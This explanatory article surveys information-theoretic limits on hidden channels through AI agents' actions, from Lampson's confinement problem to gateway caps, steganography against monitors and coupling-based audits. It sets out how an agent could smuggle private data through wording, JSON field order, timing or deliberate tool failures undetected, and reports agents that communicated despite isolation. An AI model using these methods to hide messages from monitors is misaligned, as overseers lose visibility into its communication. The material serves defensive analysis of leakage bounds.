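# Information-theoretic bounds on hidden channels through an agent's action space

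## What a hidden channel through actions is, and how information is measured

An AI agent is a program, now usually built on a large language model, that takes actions as well as answering questions. It sends messages, calls software tools with particular arguments, and does each at a particular time. The set of everything it may output at a step is its action space. When more than one output is acceptable, the agent has a choice, and anyone who sees the choice can learn something from it. A hidden channel passes information through permitted actions that the system's designers did not intend to carry it. Computer security researchers have studied such channels in ordinary programs for about fifty years and call them covert channels. Information theory provides the unit of measurement, the bit, and upper limits on how many bits can get through.

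### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to a service, a program owned by someone else, and wants it to do its work without passing the data to its owner. Access controls can stop the service from writing to the owner's files or sending the owner a message. But the owner must get a copy of the bill, and the service can hide data in the amount. A bill anywhere from $100.00 to $199.99 has 10,000 possible values, enough to answer 13 yes-or-no questions about the customer. If bills must be in whole dollars, 100 values remain, enough for six questions. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill could still leak "a few bits or tens of bits" and thought that eliminating the leak would take more far-reaching measures. The customer is also unlikely to notice a leak, because it generally leaves no evidence,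 whereas a service that does its job badly leaves wrong answers.

Lampson offered two remedies. The first is to remove the channel by taking the choice away from the service. The customer calculates the bill from the vendor's published prices, and the service can only accept or reject the job. (A rejection that the owner can see is still a signal with two values, an issue that recurs with AI agents.) Where the channel is a side effect, such as the load the service puts on the computer, the operating system has to make the program's behaviour match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating pointless disk traffic. This can be inefficient. The second remedy is to leave the channel open but limit its capacity, which is more efficient and suits a customer who can accept some leakage.

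Lampson used "covert" only for channels that nobody meant to carry information, such as system load, and classed the bill as a "legitimate" channel that the service misuses. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* reports that later usage widened "covert" and moved cases like the bill under the name "information hiding". Most of what an agent could leak through its choice of words or tools resembles the bill. The term "hidden channel" covers both kinds, and the same arithmetic applies to each.

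AI agents make the problem harder. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) points out that a trained agent generally has no complete specification to certify it against, and that the planning and tool-use skills people want from agents are also the skills needed to build a hidden channel. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated an incident at OpenAI for the evaluation organisation METR and found that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

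### An assistant, an outside agent and 16 routes

*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. An assistant reads private incident records and tells an outside agent which of 16 routes each incident should take. There is one route for each combination of four fault domains and four severity levels. The correct route, R, is the task state, meaning the part of what the assistant knows that its task requires it to act on or report. Each record also contains administrative details that routing does not need, and B is one yes-or-no fact among them. All 16 routes are equally likely, and B is equally likely to be yes or no whatever the route.

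The assistant's message, Z, consists of the route and a spare choice J with two possible values, such as which of two equivalent wordings to use. An honest assistant picks J at random, while a leaking one sets J equal to B. Both always name the correct route, so they do the task equally well, but an outside agent that knows the convention can learn B from the leaking assistant's J. Pandey and colleagues also ran the task with a real language model as the assistant.

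Here the assistant is the sender and the outside agent is the receiver. A monitor sees the messages between them but does not change them, so if it suspects J it can raise an alarm, but J still arrives. A gateway is a trusted component on the path that can rewrite, delay or refuse messages, so it can remove J.

### What a channel can consist of, and who means it

The classic division is between storage channels and timing channels. *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), a manual for the US government's computer security evaluators, gives the official definitions. In a storage channel, one process writes directly or indirectly to a storage location, and another reads it. In a timing channel, one process varies its use of a shared resource to change the response time another process observes. For example, two programs on one processor can agree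 on a series of moments. At each moment, the sender runs to send a 1 or stays idle to send a 0. The receiver can tell which happened because it cannot run while the sender does.

In the routing case, the wording is a storage channel and the pause before the assistant replies is a timing channel. Gligor concedes that there is no fundamental theoretical distinction between the two, since a storage channel becomes a timing channel once the two parties coordinate by a clock instead of by shared variables. The distinction is still made because the defences differ. Rewriting a message, for example, does not change when it arrives.

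Coordination was a burden for the older channels. One of Lampson's examples signals through file locks and needs three files to send a single stream of bits, one for the data and two for the parties to tell each other that a bit is ready or received. Agents that exchange messages in order don't need these extra signals, because the boundaries between messages already separate the symbols.

A covert channel in the strict sense has a sender who encodes information on purpose, while a side channel leaks it unintentionally. For example, if an honest assistant happens to write slightly longer summaries for records where B is "yes", a receiver who notices the pattern learns something about B. Pandey and colleagues treat their "honest" sender only as a baseline, since its ordinary messages may already reveal private facts. The measures that follow count bits regardless of intent, so a limit that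 holds for a sender trying to leak as much as possible also holds for one that leaks by accident.

Limiting communication is also a different aim from detecting it. Steganography hides messages inside innocent ones so that an observer doesn't notice they exist. Millen's standard example stores a secret in the two lowest-order bits of every pixel in a picture. A sender who must stay unnoticed has to keep its outputs looking normal, which can only narrow its options, so a cap on capacity applies whether or not the sender tries to hide. However, an observer's failure to notice a message doesn't show that no information passed.

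### Entropy and conditional entropy

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured uncertainty by entropy. For a random quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all values of X. When n values are equally likely this comes to log₂ n, the largest entropy that n values allow. The route has entropy log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The route and B together, which make up the private state S, have 32 equally likely combinations and so 5 bits. Unequal odds lower the figure. If half of all incidents took one route and the other 15 routes shared the rest equally, the route's entropy would drop to about 2.95 bits, because an outsider could often guess it.

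Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. An outsider who learns only the severity level of an incident still has four fault domains to choose among, so H(R|severity) = 2 bits. After a full message from the honest assistant, the receiver knows the route but nothing about B, so H(S|Z) = 1 bit. A message from the leaking assistant removes that uncertainty too, so H(S|Z) = 0.

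### Mutual information

The difference between the uncertainty before and the uncertainty after is the mutual information,

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

the number of bits that observing Y reveals, on average, about X. The honest assistant's messages carry I(S;Z) = 5 − 1 = 4 bits about the private state and the leaking assistant's carry 5.

The assistant must send four of those bits to do its job, so messages that carried no information about the records would be safe but useless. The relevant quantity is I(B;Z|R), the information a message Z gives about B to someone who already knows the route R. It is 0 bits for the honest assistant and 1 bit for the leaking one.

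Mutual information is zero exactly when two quantities are statistically independent, and no decoder can then recover anything about one from the other. Millen (1987) relies on this fact in *Covert Channel Capacity*, which brought Shannon's measures to covert channels in computer systems. But the calculation has to include everything the receiver has. Suppose the two agents share a secret random bit K, fresh for each message, and the assistant sets J to B when K is 0 and to the opposite of B when K is 1. To anyone without K, the wording is a fair coin flip, and I(B;Z|R) = 0, yet the receiver has K and recovers B every time. Pandey and colleagues count the key as part of what the receiver observes, which raises the result to 1 bit.

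Noise reduces mutual information. In Shannon's example, a line carries 1,000 binary symbols per second and garbles one in a hundred. It transmits 919 bits per second, not 990, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong, and that uncertainty removes 0.081 bits per symbol. The same calculation applies to the spare choice J. If a gateway randomly flips the wording in one message out of a hundred, the leak falls from 1 bit to 0.919. It falls to 0.53 with one flip in ten, 0.19 with one in four, and zero with one in two.

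### Capacity

Mutual information depends on how the sender happens to use the channel. Capacity takes the best use available:

C = max I(X;Y), over all probability distributions of the input X.

The difference between the information leaked and the channel's capacity matters to a defender. Suppose B is "yes" in only one record out of ten. The leaking assistant's wording then reveals just 0.47 bits per message, since the receiver would usually have guessed "no" correctly anyway. The spare choice still has a capacity of 1 bit, and a better-organised assistant could use the rest of it by compressing the B values of many records and adding other private facts. A defender who took the measured 0.47 bits as the limit would underestimate the possible leak by about a factor of two.

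Shannon proved that some code can make errors as rare as desired at any rate below the capacity C, but that no code can do so at any rate above C. Reliable communication over a noisy channel therefore doesn't require reducing the rate towards zero. Codes that come close to capacity work on long blocks, however, so two agents that exchange only a handful of messages should expect less than C bits per message if they want them error-free. For system load, Lampson concluded that a suitable code will get data through however small the effect, provided it is not zero.

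How much noise reduces a hidden channel's capacity depends on who knows what the noise is. Millen analyzed a simple machine with a single on-off state that any of three users can flip. One user tries to signal to another by flipping it, and everyone else's flips act as noise. If the total number of those other flips is equally likely to be even or odd, and the receiver can neither see nor control them, the capacity is zero. If the receiver knows what they are, it can subtract their effect, and the capacity is one bit per observation. Likewise, randomizing an agent's outputs at a gateway provides no protection if the agents can predict or observe the random choices.

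Multiplying capacity per message by the number of messages per second gives capacity in bits per second, the unit official guidelines later used for their thresholds. Security engineers often call this rate "bandwidth", which Gligor admits is an abuse of the term. An assistant that handles one record a minute and leaks one bit each time leaks 1,440 bits a day. At that rate, a 512-bit encryption key, Millen's example of a short secret worth stealing, would leak in about eight and a half hours. Some secrets are far shorter, and if B is a medical diagnosis, leaking one bit is enough to cause harm.

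### The data-processing inequality

Gateway defences rest on one theorem. Suppose the private state S influences the message Z, and the gateway then turns Z into an output C using nothing except Z and perhaps some random numbers of its own. Then

I(S;C) ≤ I(S;Z).

Later processing, including anything the receiver does, cannot add information about the source. A defender who has capped the information in C therefore does not need to worry about how good the receiver's decoder is. This is a large advantage over monitoring, where the defender has to guess the code.

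The theorem does not guarantee that a gateway reduces the information. A gateway that always swaps the two wordings changes every message but removes no information, because the swap can be undone. It can reduce the information only by merging outputs or randomizing them.

In the routing case, the gateway can read the route and forward only that. Sixteen possible outputs carry at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and if the route is always correct, it reveals nothing further about B, so I(B;C|R) = 0. But Pandey and colleagues note that a small set of outputs does not by itself protect the rest of the private state. An assistant willing to misroute incidents could agree with the receiver that an even-numbered route means "yes" and an odd-numbered one "no". It would then leak B perfectly within the 4-bit cap, while misrouting about half the incidents. If the receiver can see when the gateway refuses a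 malformed message, refusal becomes a seventeenth output that the assistant can trigger at will, and the cap rises to about 4.09 bits.

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) applies the inequality to a gateway between a language model and its software tools. The gateway allows a tool call only if the capability it needs, such as reading files or reaching the network, is on a declared list. With ten declared capabilities, each call has eleven possible outcomes, including denial, so the outcome conveys at most log₂ 11 ≈ 3.5 bits. This bound covers only which capability the model invoked. A file path or web address sent with the call carries additional bits, usually many more than 3.5.

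The inequality also assumes that the receiver sees only the gateway's output. A gateway that forwards each message immediately breaks this assumption, because the timing of the assistant's messages reaches the receiver unchanged. If the assistant can choose among four pauses that the receiver can tell apart, it can send up to log₂ 4 = 2 more bits per message, however thoroughly the gateway rewrites the text.

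## How many bits an action space can carry

### Counting distinguishable actions

Suppose that at one step the receiver sees one of K possible outcomes, Y. However the agent encodes the private state S,

I(S;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|S) ≤ H(Y) ≤ log₂ K.

The first inequality holds because entropy is never negative, and the second because K values have the most entropy when they are equally likely. So one choice among K distinguishable actions carries at most log₂ K bits. T steps allow Kᵀ possible sequences, so they carry at most T log₂ K bits. The steps don't have to be independent, because the bound counts whole sequences. Letting the agent stop early adds less than one bit. In the capability gateway that Metere describes, each tool call has eleven possible outcomes, so the outcomes of eight calls form about 214 million possible sequences and carry at most 27.7 bits.

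A sender reaches the bound if it uses all K actions equally often and the receiver never confuses them. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) has a short proof that, similarly, the capacity of a deterministic program is the logarithm of the number of outputs it can produce. The worst leak can therefore be measured by counting outputs.

As with the private fact B, normal use can leak far less than the capacity. *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities* (2010) gives an extreme example, a password check that answers "yes" or "no". Its capacity is 1 bit, but if the password is a random 64-bit string, one guess reveals only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because the answer is almost certain to be "no". An agent that picks its own outputs can make them equally likely, so the bound for an agent that may be trying to leak should use the count of possible outputs.

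Silence is also an outcome if the receiver can notice it, so K, the number of possible outcomes, is 2 even if only one message is permitted. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by sending or not sending.

### What the receiver can tell apart

K is the number of actions the receiver can tell apart, which may be very different from the number available to the agent. If all tool calls look the same from outside, an agent with 500 tools leaks nothing through its choice of tool. Even a single tool can leak a great deal if it accepts free text.

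*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably an attacker can read such signals from web agents. The attacker's page offered an agent four references, one of which matched what the agent was privately looking for. The page tied each reference to a different signal, and the attacker tried to infer the match from the requests that reached its server. Identifying one of four references reveals at most 2 bits. When the signal was which link the agent opened, the attacker was right in 93.8% of the trials that produced a signal. Accuracy was 73.5% when the signal was the number of requests and 58.6% when it was their delay. If the four references are equally likely and the errors fall evenly on the wrong three, these accuracies correspond to about 1.57, 0.75 and 0.37 bits.

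Having more options to choose from didn't help either. An agent can fetch four resources in 24 different orders, which is 4.6 bits, but using the order to signal the same four references gave only 67.9% accuracy because agents reorder requests or send them in parallel.

These agents were not trying to leak, and a cooperating sender could repeat itself or avoid signals that the receiver confuses, so the measured figures are not upper bounds. A safe upper bound assumes that the receiver can distinguish any two outputs unless something on the path makes them identical. Noise can only lower the true capacity below that bound.

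What counts as one outcome is less obvious when an agent does several things between two observations. Millen addressed this in 1987 for multi-user computers. Security models of the time covered only whether information could flow at all. In a notable one by Goguen and Meseguer, user X is "non-interfering" with user Y if deleting X's commands from any sequence of commands leaves Y's view unchanged. Millen treated the same machine as a Shannon channel. Each use of the channel, or trial, ends when Y sees an output. The input is the whole sequence of commands X has issued since Y's previous output, and other users' commands determine the noise.

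Millen then proved that non-interference implies I(X;Y) = 0, provided X's commands are independent of everyone else's. The converse is false. In the on-off machine described earlier, the capacity is 1 − H(V) bits per trial, where V is whether the other users make an odd or even number of flips. When H(V) = 1, the capacity is zero, but X still interferes with Y. This counts as a possible flow in the yes-or-no model because of an implicit assumption that Y may know or control everyone else's inputs.

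Millen's definition of a trial also applies to agents. If an assistant makes six internal tool calls and then sends one message to an outside agent, the calls are part of the input and only the message is an output, so K is the number of possible messages. The resulting bound is in bits per trial. Converting it to bits per second takes more care when some actions last longer than others, as the section on timing explains.

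### Adding up the layers

An agent's output usually combines several choices: which tool to call, what arguments to give it, what order to put the fields in, how to word any text, and which plan to follow. If Y₁ to Yₙ are these layers, then

H(Y₁, …, Yₙ) = H(Y₁) + H(Y₂|Y₁) + … + H(Yₙ|Y₁, …, Yₙ₋₁) ≤ log₂ K₁ + … + log₂ Kₙ,

where Kᵢ is the largest number of values that layer i can take, given any choice in the earlier layers. Adding the layers' bits can therefore overstate the total but never understate it. It overstates the total when layers overlap, for example when the plan dictates which tool to call.

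Measuring the leak in each layer separately and adding the results can underestimate the total. *An Entropy Conservation Law for Testing the Completeness of Covert Channel Analysis* (Browne, 1994) describes a machine with two secret input bits and three public output bits. Any one or two of the outputs look like fair coin flips whatever the inputs, so an analyst who studies the outputs separately finds only channels of zero capacity. But the inputs change the odds that the three outputs add up to an odd number, so together the outputs have a capacity of about 0.29 bits per clock tick. Similarly, an agent could pass separate tests of its tool choices, field order and wording while encoding a secret in the combination.

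An agent can hide information in the order of a tool call's fields, which is easy to overlook. Tools often receive their arguments in JSON, a text format of named fields whose order usually doesn't affect the software. N fields have N! possible orders, so their order can carry up to log₂ N! bits, which is 2.6 bits for three fields, 6.9 for five and 21.8 for ten. Metere's list of hiding places in text also includes invisible characters, look-alike letters from other alphabets, repeated spaces and message length.

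Wording is usually the layer of an action space that can carry the most bits. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length* (Norelli and Bronstein, 2025) puts a typical vocabulary at 100,000 tokens, so a free choice of one token carries 16.6 bits. Most sequences chosen this way would be gibberish, but the paper shows that one readable text can conceal another with the same number of tokens.

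A tighter limit applies if the text must follow the model's normal probabilities exactly. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) shows that a hidden message can then have, on average, no more bits than the entropy of the visible text. Token entropy can overstate this limit, because different token sequences can print as the same characters. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes an encoder that uses close to 100% of the available entropy, so a capable sender can nearly reach the limit. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured token entropy in one family of models over 200 questions and found that it fell from 1.175 to 0.776 per token with preference tuning, a late training stage based on which answers people prefer. That is roughly one bit per token, whether the figures are in bits or in natural-logarithm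 units.

Suppose the routing assistant reports each incident through a tool call with five fields: fault domain, severity, review time, next step and a 40-token summary. The tool has two interchangeable names, and any of eight review times and any of four next steps would work equally well. The outside agent needs only the route, which combines domain and severity.

| Layer | Possible values | Bits | Needed for the route | Left over |
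|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool name | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Domain and severity | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Review time | 8 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Field order | 120 | 6.9 | 0 | 6.9 |
| Next step | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wording of summary | about 1 bit per token | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | | 56.9 | 4 | 52.9 |

About 53 of the 57 bits are unnecessary for routing. At that rate, the 512-bit encryption key from the previous section would leak in ten calls. The wording row is an estimate that holds only if the summary has to look like the model's ordinary writing. If nothing enforces that, 40 tokens can carry up to 664 bits, and the other layers add little by comparison. If the outside agent needs some facts from the summary to do its job, the bits that convey them belong in the "needed" column.

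### Why the leftover is the quantity to bound

Let N be everything in the private state apart from the route R. Pandey and colleagues split the information in a message Z into two parts:

I(S;Z) = I(R;Z) + I(N;Z|R).

The task requires the first part, which is 4 bits if the assistant always reports the correct route. The second is what leaks beyond the task. A defender generally can't calculate it, because it depends on a convention that only the sender and receiver know. However,

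H(Z|R) = I(N;Z|R) + H(Z|R,N).

The left side is how uncertain the message is to someone who already knows the correct route. It equals the leak plus noise, which is variation that the private state does not explain. Browne calls the general version an entropy conservation law. Under this law, if an onlooker knows everything they are authorized to know, any remaining uncertainty about the output comes from covert channels or noise.

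For the spare choice J in the earlier example, H(Z|R) is 1 bit for both assistants. The honest assistant fills that bit with noise, and the leaking one with B. A defender who limits H(Z|R) limits the leak without having to know which assistant is running.

This limit also covers agents that share a secret key, as in the earlier example. If the key is independent of the private state, the receiver's information is

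I(N;Z,key|R) = I(N;Z|R,key) ≤ H(Z|R),

so the key doesn't let the pair exceed the cap.

The cap has to come from the choices open to the agent, because the variety of its past messages can be misleading, as the password check shows. For a route r that leaves Mᵣ possible messages, the worst case is log₂ Mᵣ bits, and the overall cap is the average of this over all routes. Mᵣ must include messages that name the wrong route, unless something stops the agent from sending them. In the odd-and-even code from the previous section, the assistant sends only a route, yet H(Z|R) is 1 bit because the assistant misroutes incidents to signal B. Such errors reduce its task performance, which limits how often it can make them. A later section covers this trade-off.

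The remaining capacity can be very small when a defender can determine nearly every choice. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker who controls a server running a language model and hides the model's stolen weights in its replies. A separate verifier reruns the model with the same random seed and checks each token. If Aₜ is the set of tokens that would pass at position t, the replies can carry at most Σ log₂ |Aₜ| bits without failing the check. In their experiments, small rounding differences between runs left more than one plausible token at only about 2% of positions. With two options at each of these positions, the capacity is 0.02 bits per token, compared with roughly one bit when the sender is free to sample. Rinberg and colleagues warn that an attacker might find prompts with more open positions,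 so the 2% measured on ordinary prompts is not guaranteed to hold.

### Conversations with an adaptive sender

Agents exchange many messages, and a sender can base each one on what has happened so far. Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, gives bounds for a whole transcript. Let Eₜ be everything the receiver sees at turn t, including text, metadata, tool calls and timing. Let A be the task information for all turns, together with any public random numbers the agents use. If the leakage at each turn satisfies

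I(S;Eₜ|A, E₁, …, Eₜ₋₁) ≤ bₜ,

then the leakage of the whole transcript satisfies

I(S;E₁, …, E_T|A) ≤ b₁ + … + b_T.

The proof uses the chain rule. For two turns,

H(E₁,E₂|A) = H(E₁|A) + H(E₂|A,E₁),

and the same equation holds if S is added to every condition. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

I(S;E₁,E₂|A) = I(S;E₁|A) + I(S;E₂|A,E₁).

Each further turn adds a term of the same kind, and replacing each term with its upper limit bₜ gives the theorem. The proof makes no assumption about the sender's strategy, because each term already accounts for the earlier messages.

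The result fails if each turn's leak is measured without conditioning on the history. Suppose the assistant disguises B with a random key bit, as before, but sends the key openly at turn 1 and the disguised B at turn 2. Neither message alone reveals anything about B, so the separate leaks add up to zero, but the two together reveal B. Given the first message, the second carries 1 bit about B, and the theorem's total includes that bit.

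The counting bound supplies a value for bₜ that holds after any history: the logarithm of the number of things the receiver could see at that turn. Where some of those things are hard to count, Tailor separates them out. Write Vₜ for the message's content in a restricted format and Uₜ for everything else that could vary, such as timing, tool details and effects on the environment. If A, Vₜ and Uₜ together determine Eₜ, the data-processing inequality and the chain rule give

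I(S;Eₜ|A,past) ≤ I(S;Vₜ|A,past) + I(S;Uₜ|A,past,Vₜ),

where "past" means the earlier messages. The system's operator declares an allowance ρₜ for the last term. Adding up the turns, total leakage is at most the sum of the content terms plus the sum of the allowances.

This is standard information theory, and how much protection it gives depends on the assumptions. Tailor assumes without proof that the allowances are large enough. If an operator allows 1 bit per turn for timing but the receiver can distinguish 16 delays, the stated total may be too low by 3 bits every turn. The bound also fails if any message can bypass the checks, or if the receiver sees something that Eₜ leaves out. It must also be conditioned on any shared key. Because A is taken as known, the bound doesn't count what the task information itself reveals about S, which matters if an agent can influence which tasks come later.

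Tailor also proves a lower bound. Suppose M plans are equally acceptable, the sender may choose freely among them, and the receiver can tell which one it chose. The sender can then assign a different secret to each plan, and if the secrets are equally likely, the receiver learns log₂ M bits. The counting bound shows that log₂ M bits is also the maximum, so the choice of plan has a capacity of exactly log₂ M bits.

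This limits what tidying up the format can achieve. In the tool call above, a gateway could impose one tool name and one field order, which removes 7.9 bits, and drop the summary, which removes 40. The review time and the next step would remain. These are semantic choices, whose options are all acceptable but differ in meaning, so a rewrite that preserves meaning cannot merge them. Removing this part of the channel requires taking the decision away from the agent, for example with the public tie-break rule in Tailor's admission protocol, described in a later section. If the agent still makes these choices, they carry 5 bits per call, and the 512-bit key leaks in 103 calls instead of ten.

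## What watching an agent's outputs can and cannot rule out

A monitor sees an agent's outputs but doesn't change them, so every bit counted in the previous section can still reach the receiver. Monitoring helps only if the monitor can detect that something is hidden and someone acts on the alarm. Detection depends mainly on how closely the sender can imitate honest outputs.

### The prisoners' problem

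Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages only if he can read them, so they must hide the plan in messages that look harmless.

The problem grew out of arms control. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, considers messages that leave a host country to show whether it is keeping to a nuclear test ban. The host wants to check that the messages contain only the agreed data, and the receiver wants to be sure that the host has not forged them. If the sender encrypts each message with a secret key and gives the host another key that can only decrypt, the host can read the messages but not forge them. The sender could still hide one extra bit in a message by choosing between two encryption keys whose outputs both decrypt to the same message. The host would find exactly the message it expected, while the receiver could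 tell which key the sender had used.

Sending that bit makes forgery easier. In Simmons's example, genuine messages end in 16 zeros, so a random forgery succeeds once in 65,536 attempts. With two keys, twice as many encrypted messages count as genuine, so a forgery succeeds once in 32,768. Simmons then showed that some digital signature schemes let a sender hide data without making forgery easier. These schemes require the signer to pick a random number for each signature, and the signer can use a hidden message instead. A third of the transmitted bits can then be hidden data, readable by anyone who knows the signer's secret key, and every signature still passes the check. An agent's free choice of wording gives it a similar opportunity to hide data.

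### Measuring how well a message hides

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treated the warden's job as a statistical test. Let P be the probability distribution of honest outputs, and Q the distribution when the outputs carry a hidden message. The monitor sees an output and has to decide which distribution it came from. Cachin measured the difference between the two by their relative entropy,

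D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log₂ (P(z)/Q(z)),

where the sum runs over all outputs z. It is zero when the distributions are identical, and a hiding scheme is "ε-secure" if D(P‖Q) is at most ε.

This limits every possible test. A monitor that never accuses an honest sender misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^−ε. If ε = 0.01 and a monitor falsely flags 5% of honest messages, it catches at most about 8% of the messages that hide something. But evidence accumulates, because relative entropies add up over independent messages. After 1,000 messages that each contribute 0.01, the total is 10, and the minimum chance of a miss for a monitor with no false alarms falls to 2^−10, or about one in a thousand.

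Small distortions are disproportionately hard to detect. Suppose an honest agent uses two equivalent wordings 55% and 45% of the time, and a leaking agent uses each half the time because its choices encode encrypted bits. The relative entropy between the two distributions is 0.0072 bits per message. If the honest split were 52.5% to 47.5%, half as far from even, the relative entropy would be 0.0018 bits, a quarter as much.

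However, a monitor can sometimes detect a hidden message even when the sender encrypts it and makes only small changes. Cachin describes honest messages that are long strings of bits, random except that they always contain an even number of 1s. A sender replaces the first bit with an encrypted one and adjusts the last bit so that the number of 1s is odd. This changes at most two bits, and nobody without the key can read the hidden one, but the monitor can detect every such message with certainty by checking whether the number of 1s is odd.

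The definition also depends on P accurately modeling honest messages. Encrypted text looks like random bits, so it would count as perfectly hidden if honest senders normally sent random bits. Cachin points out that no warden would let prisoners send random bits, and he considers the accuracy of the model the crucial issue for any formal treatment.

### Senders that match honest outputs exactly

*Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008) notes that if P and Q are identical, no statistical test can reliably detect the hidden message, and collecting more messages does not help.

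Such a sender can leak information quickly. Cachin proved that n independent outputs, each with entropy H, can hide up to nH bits, and that the relative entropy per output can be made as close to zero as desired by making n large. In this scheme, honest senders compress their data, which makes it look almost random, and a leaking sender mixes in encrypted bits. The remaining limit is the entropy of honest outputs, as it was for hidden text in the previous section.

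A monitor that compares distributions can therefore limit the summary in the earlier tool-call example to about 40 hidden bits instead of 664, but it cannot force the sender below that.

Matching the honest distribution is difficult for some media. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) argues that perfect hiding in digital media such as photographs is unlikely to exist, because neither the sender nor the warden has a perfect model of them. A language model, by contrast, generates text from explicit probabilities, and whoever controls the model can calculate them. Pandey and colleagues cite two methods, Meteor and Discop, that hide messages in a language model's text without changing its distribution.

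### The square-root law

A sender that cannot avoid distorting what the monitor sees can leak much less without being detected. Suppose an honest agent makes the same tool call at every step, and 10% of the calls fail for reasons outside its control. A leaking agent signals by deliberately making more calls fail. In 10,000 calls, the honest agent would have about 1,000 failures, with a standard deviation of 30, so an extra 30 failures would not stand out, but 300 would. In a million calls, it would have about 100,000 failures, with a standard deviation of 300. So with 100 times as many calls, the leaking agent can hide only about ten times as many deliberate failures.

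Under the square-root law, the number of bits a sender can hide in n uses of a channel grows only in proportion to √n, so the rate per use falls towards zero. *Covert Optical Communication* (2014) proves this limit for light signals and shows that a sender who tries to exceed it is either detected almost surely or sends a message that the receiver cannot decode reliably. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019) adds that the sender and receiver normally need a shared key, of about √n bits for standard noisy channels. They can do without one if the receiver's view of the signal is better than the monitor's.

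Mukherjee and Ulukus (2016, *Covert Bits Through Queues*) trace the square-root law to an "innocent symbol", which a sender with nothing to hide always transmits. To signal, a sender must use a different symbol, and using it too often changes what the monitor sees. They found that the law does not apply to the timing of packets in a queue, because honest timing is already random. The next section covers timing channels of this kind.

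The law also fails in some channels with an innocent symbol. For this to happen, some mixture of the sender's other options must look the same to the monitor as an honest sender, a condition that *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin, 2026) analyses. In the tool-call example, suppose the agent also has a version of the call that never fails and looks the same to the monitor. It can use this version 90% of the time and fail deliberately 10% of the time. The monitor again sees failures in 10% of calls, but now the agent chooses every one. With suitable coding, it can send up to 0.469 bits per call, or about 4,700 bits in 10,000 calls, without changing the distribution the monitor sees.

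ZivariFard and colleagues show that the condition becomes easier to meet as the number of options the sender has grows relative to the number of outcomes the monitor can distinguish. If the monitor distinguishes only two outcomes, the sender needs one option that makes the first outcome at least as likely as it is under honest behaviour, and another that makes it at most as likely. An agent with a large action space, monitored through a few summary statistics, could easily have both.

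Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, designs a detector for agents that belong to different organisations, where nobody can inspect everyone's models. The detector combines statistics on wording, timing and tool calls with the mutual information between an agent's outputs and later outcomes, such as who wins an auction. Ghanem assumes that a sender can become harder to detect only by sending less, which is true under the square-root law but not for a sender that matches the honest distribution exactly. Comparing outputs with outcomes might still catch such a sender, because outcomes provide evidence from outside the messages, but only if the secret affects an outcome the monitor can see. Ghanem's published results are placeholders, so the detector's performance is unknown.

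### Two assistants that a monitor cannot tell apart

In October 2026, Pandey and colleagues worked out what a monitor can conclude about leakage without seeing which private state lay behind each message. Their monitor is given how often each private state occurs, how the honest assistant behaves, how the receiver reacts and which attacks to suspect. It also has the exact probability of every message, so a shortage of data does not limit it.

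The routing assistants from the first section show why this matters. The honest one picks the spare choice J at random, while the leaking one sets it according to the private fact B. For any given route, the combinations of B and J have these probabilities:

| B | J | Honest assistant | Leaking assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| no | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| yes | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| yes | 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

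The monitor sees J but not B. Adding the two rows for each value of J gives a probability of 1/2 for both assistants, so the monitor can't tell them apart, even though the leaking assistant reveals one more bit about the private state. Knowing the true route doesn't help, because the same table applies to every route. Watching the receiver doesn't help either, because its actions depend only on the message.

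### How much leakage a known distribution leaves open

The monitor knows how often each private state and each message occurs, but not how they go together. A coupling is any joint distribution that keeps both sets of probabilities fixed, like the two ways of filling in the table above. Pandey and colleagues proved that the couplings correspond exactly to the senders the monitor cannot exclude. If states and messages are independent, the leakage is zero. The largest possible leakage is

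G = H(S) + H(Z) − min H(S,Z),

where the minimum is over all couplings of the private state S and the message Z. The coupling that achieves it, called a minimum-entropy coupling, ties states and messages together as tightly as the fixed probabilities allow. By blending it with the independent coupling, a sender can produce any leakage between 0 and G.

In the routing example, there are 32 equally likely private states and 32 equally likely messages. The tightest coupling pairs them one to one, so G = 5 + 5 − 5 = 5 bits. A monitor with access to only the overall message distribution cannot rule out any amount of leakage from 0 to 5 bits. If it also has the message distribution for each true route, the range narrows to 4 to 5 bits, leaving open whether B leaks.

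Under the same conditions, such an audit can determine the total leakage only if, for every task state, either no private information remains to leak or the honest message is fixed. Neither is true of most agents that write free text.

Calculating G exactly is NP-hard in general, but fast algorithms can approximate it to within one bit. That is accurate enough when many bits are at stake, but of little use when the secret is a single bit, such as a yes-or-no diagnosis.

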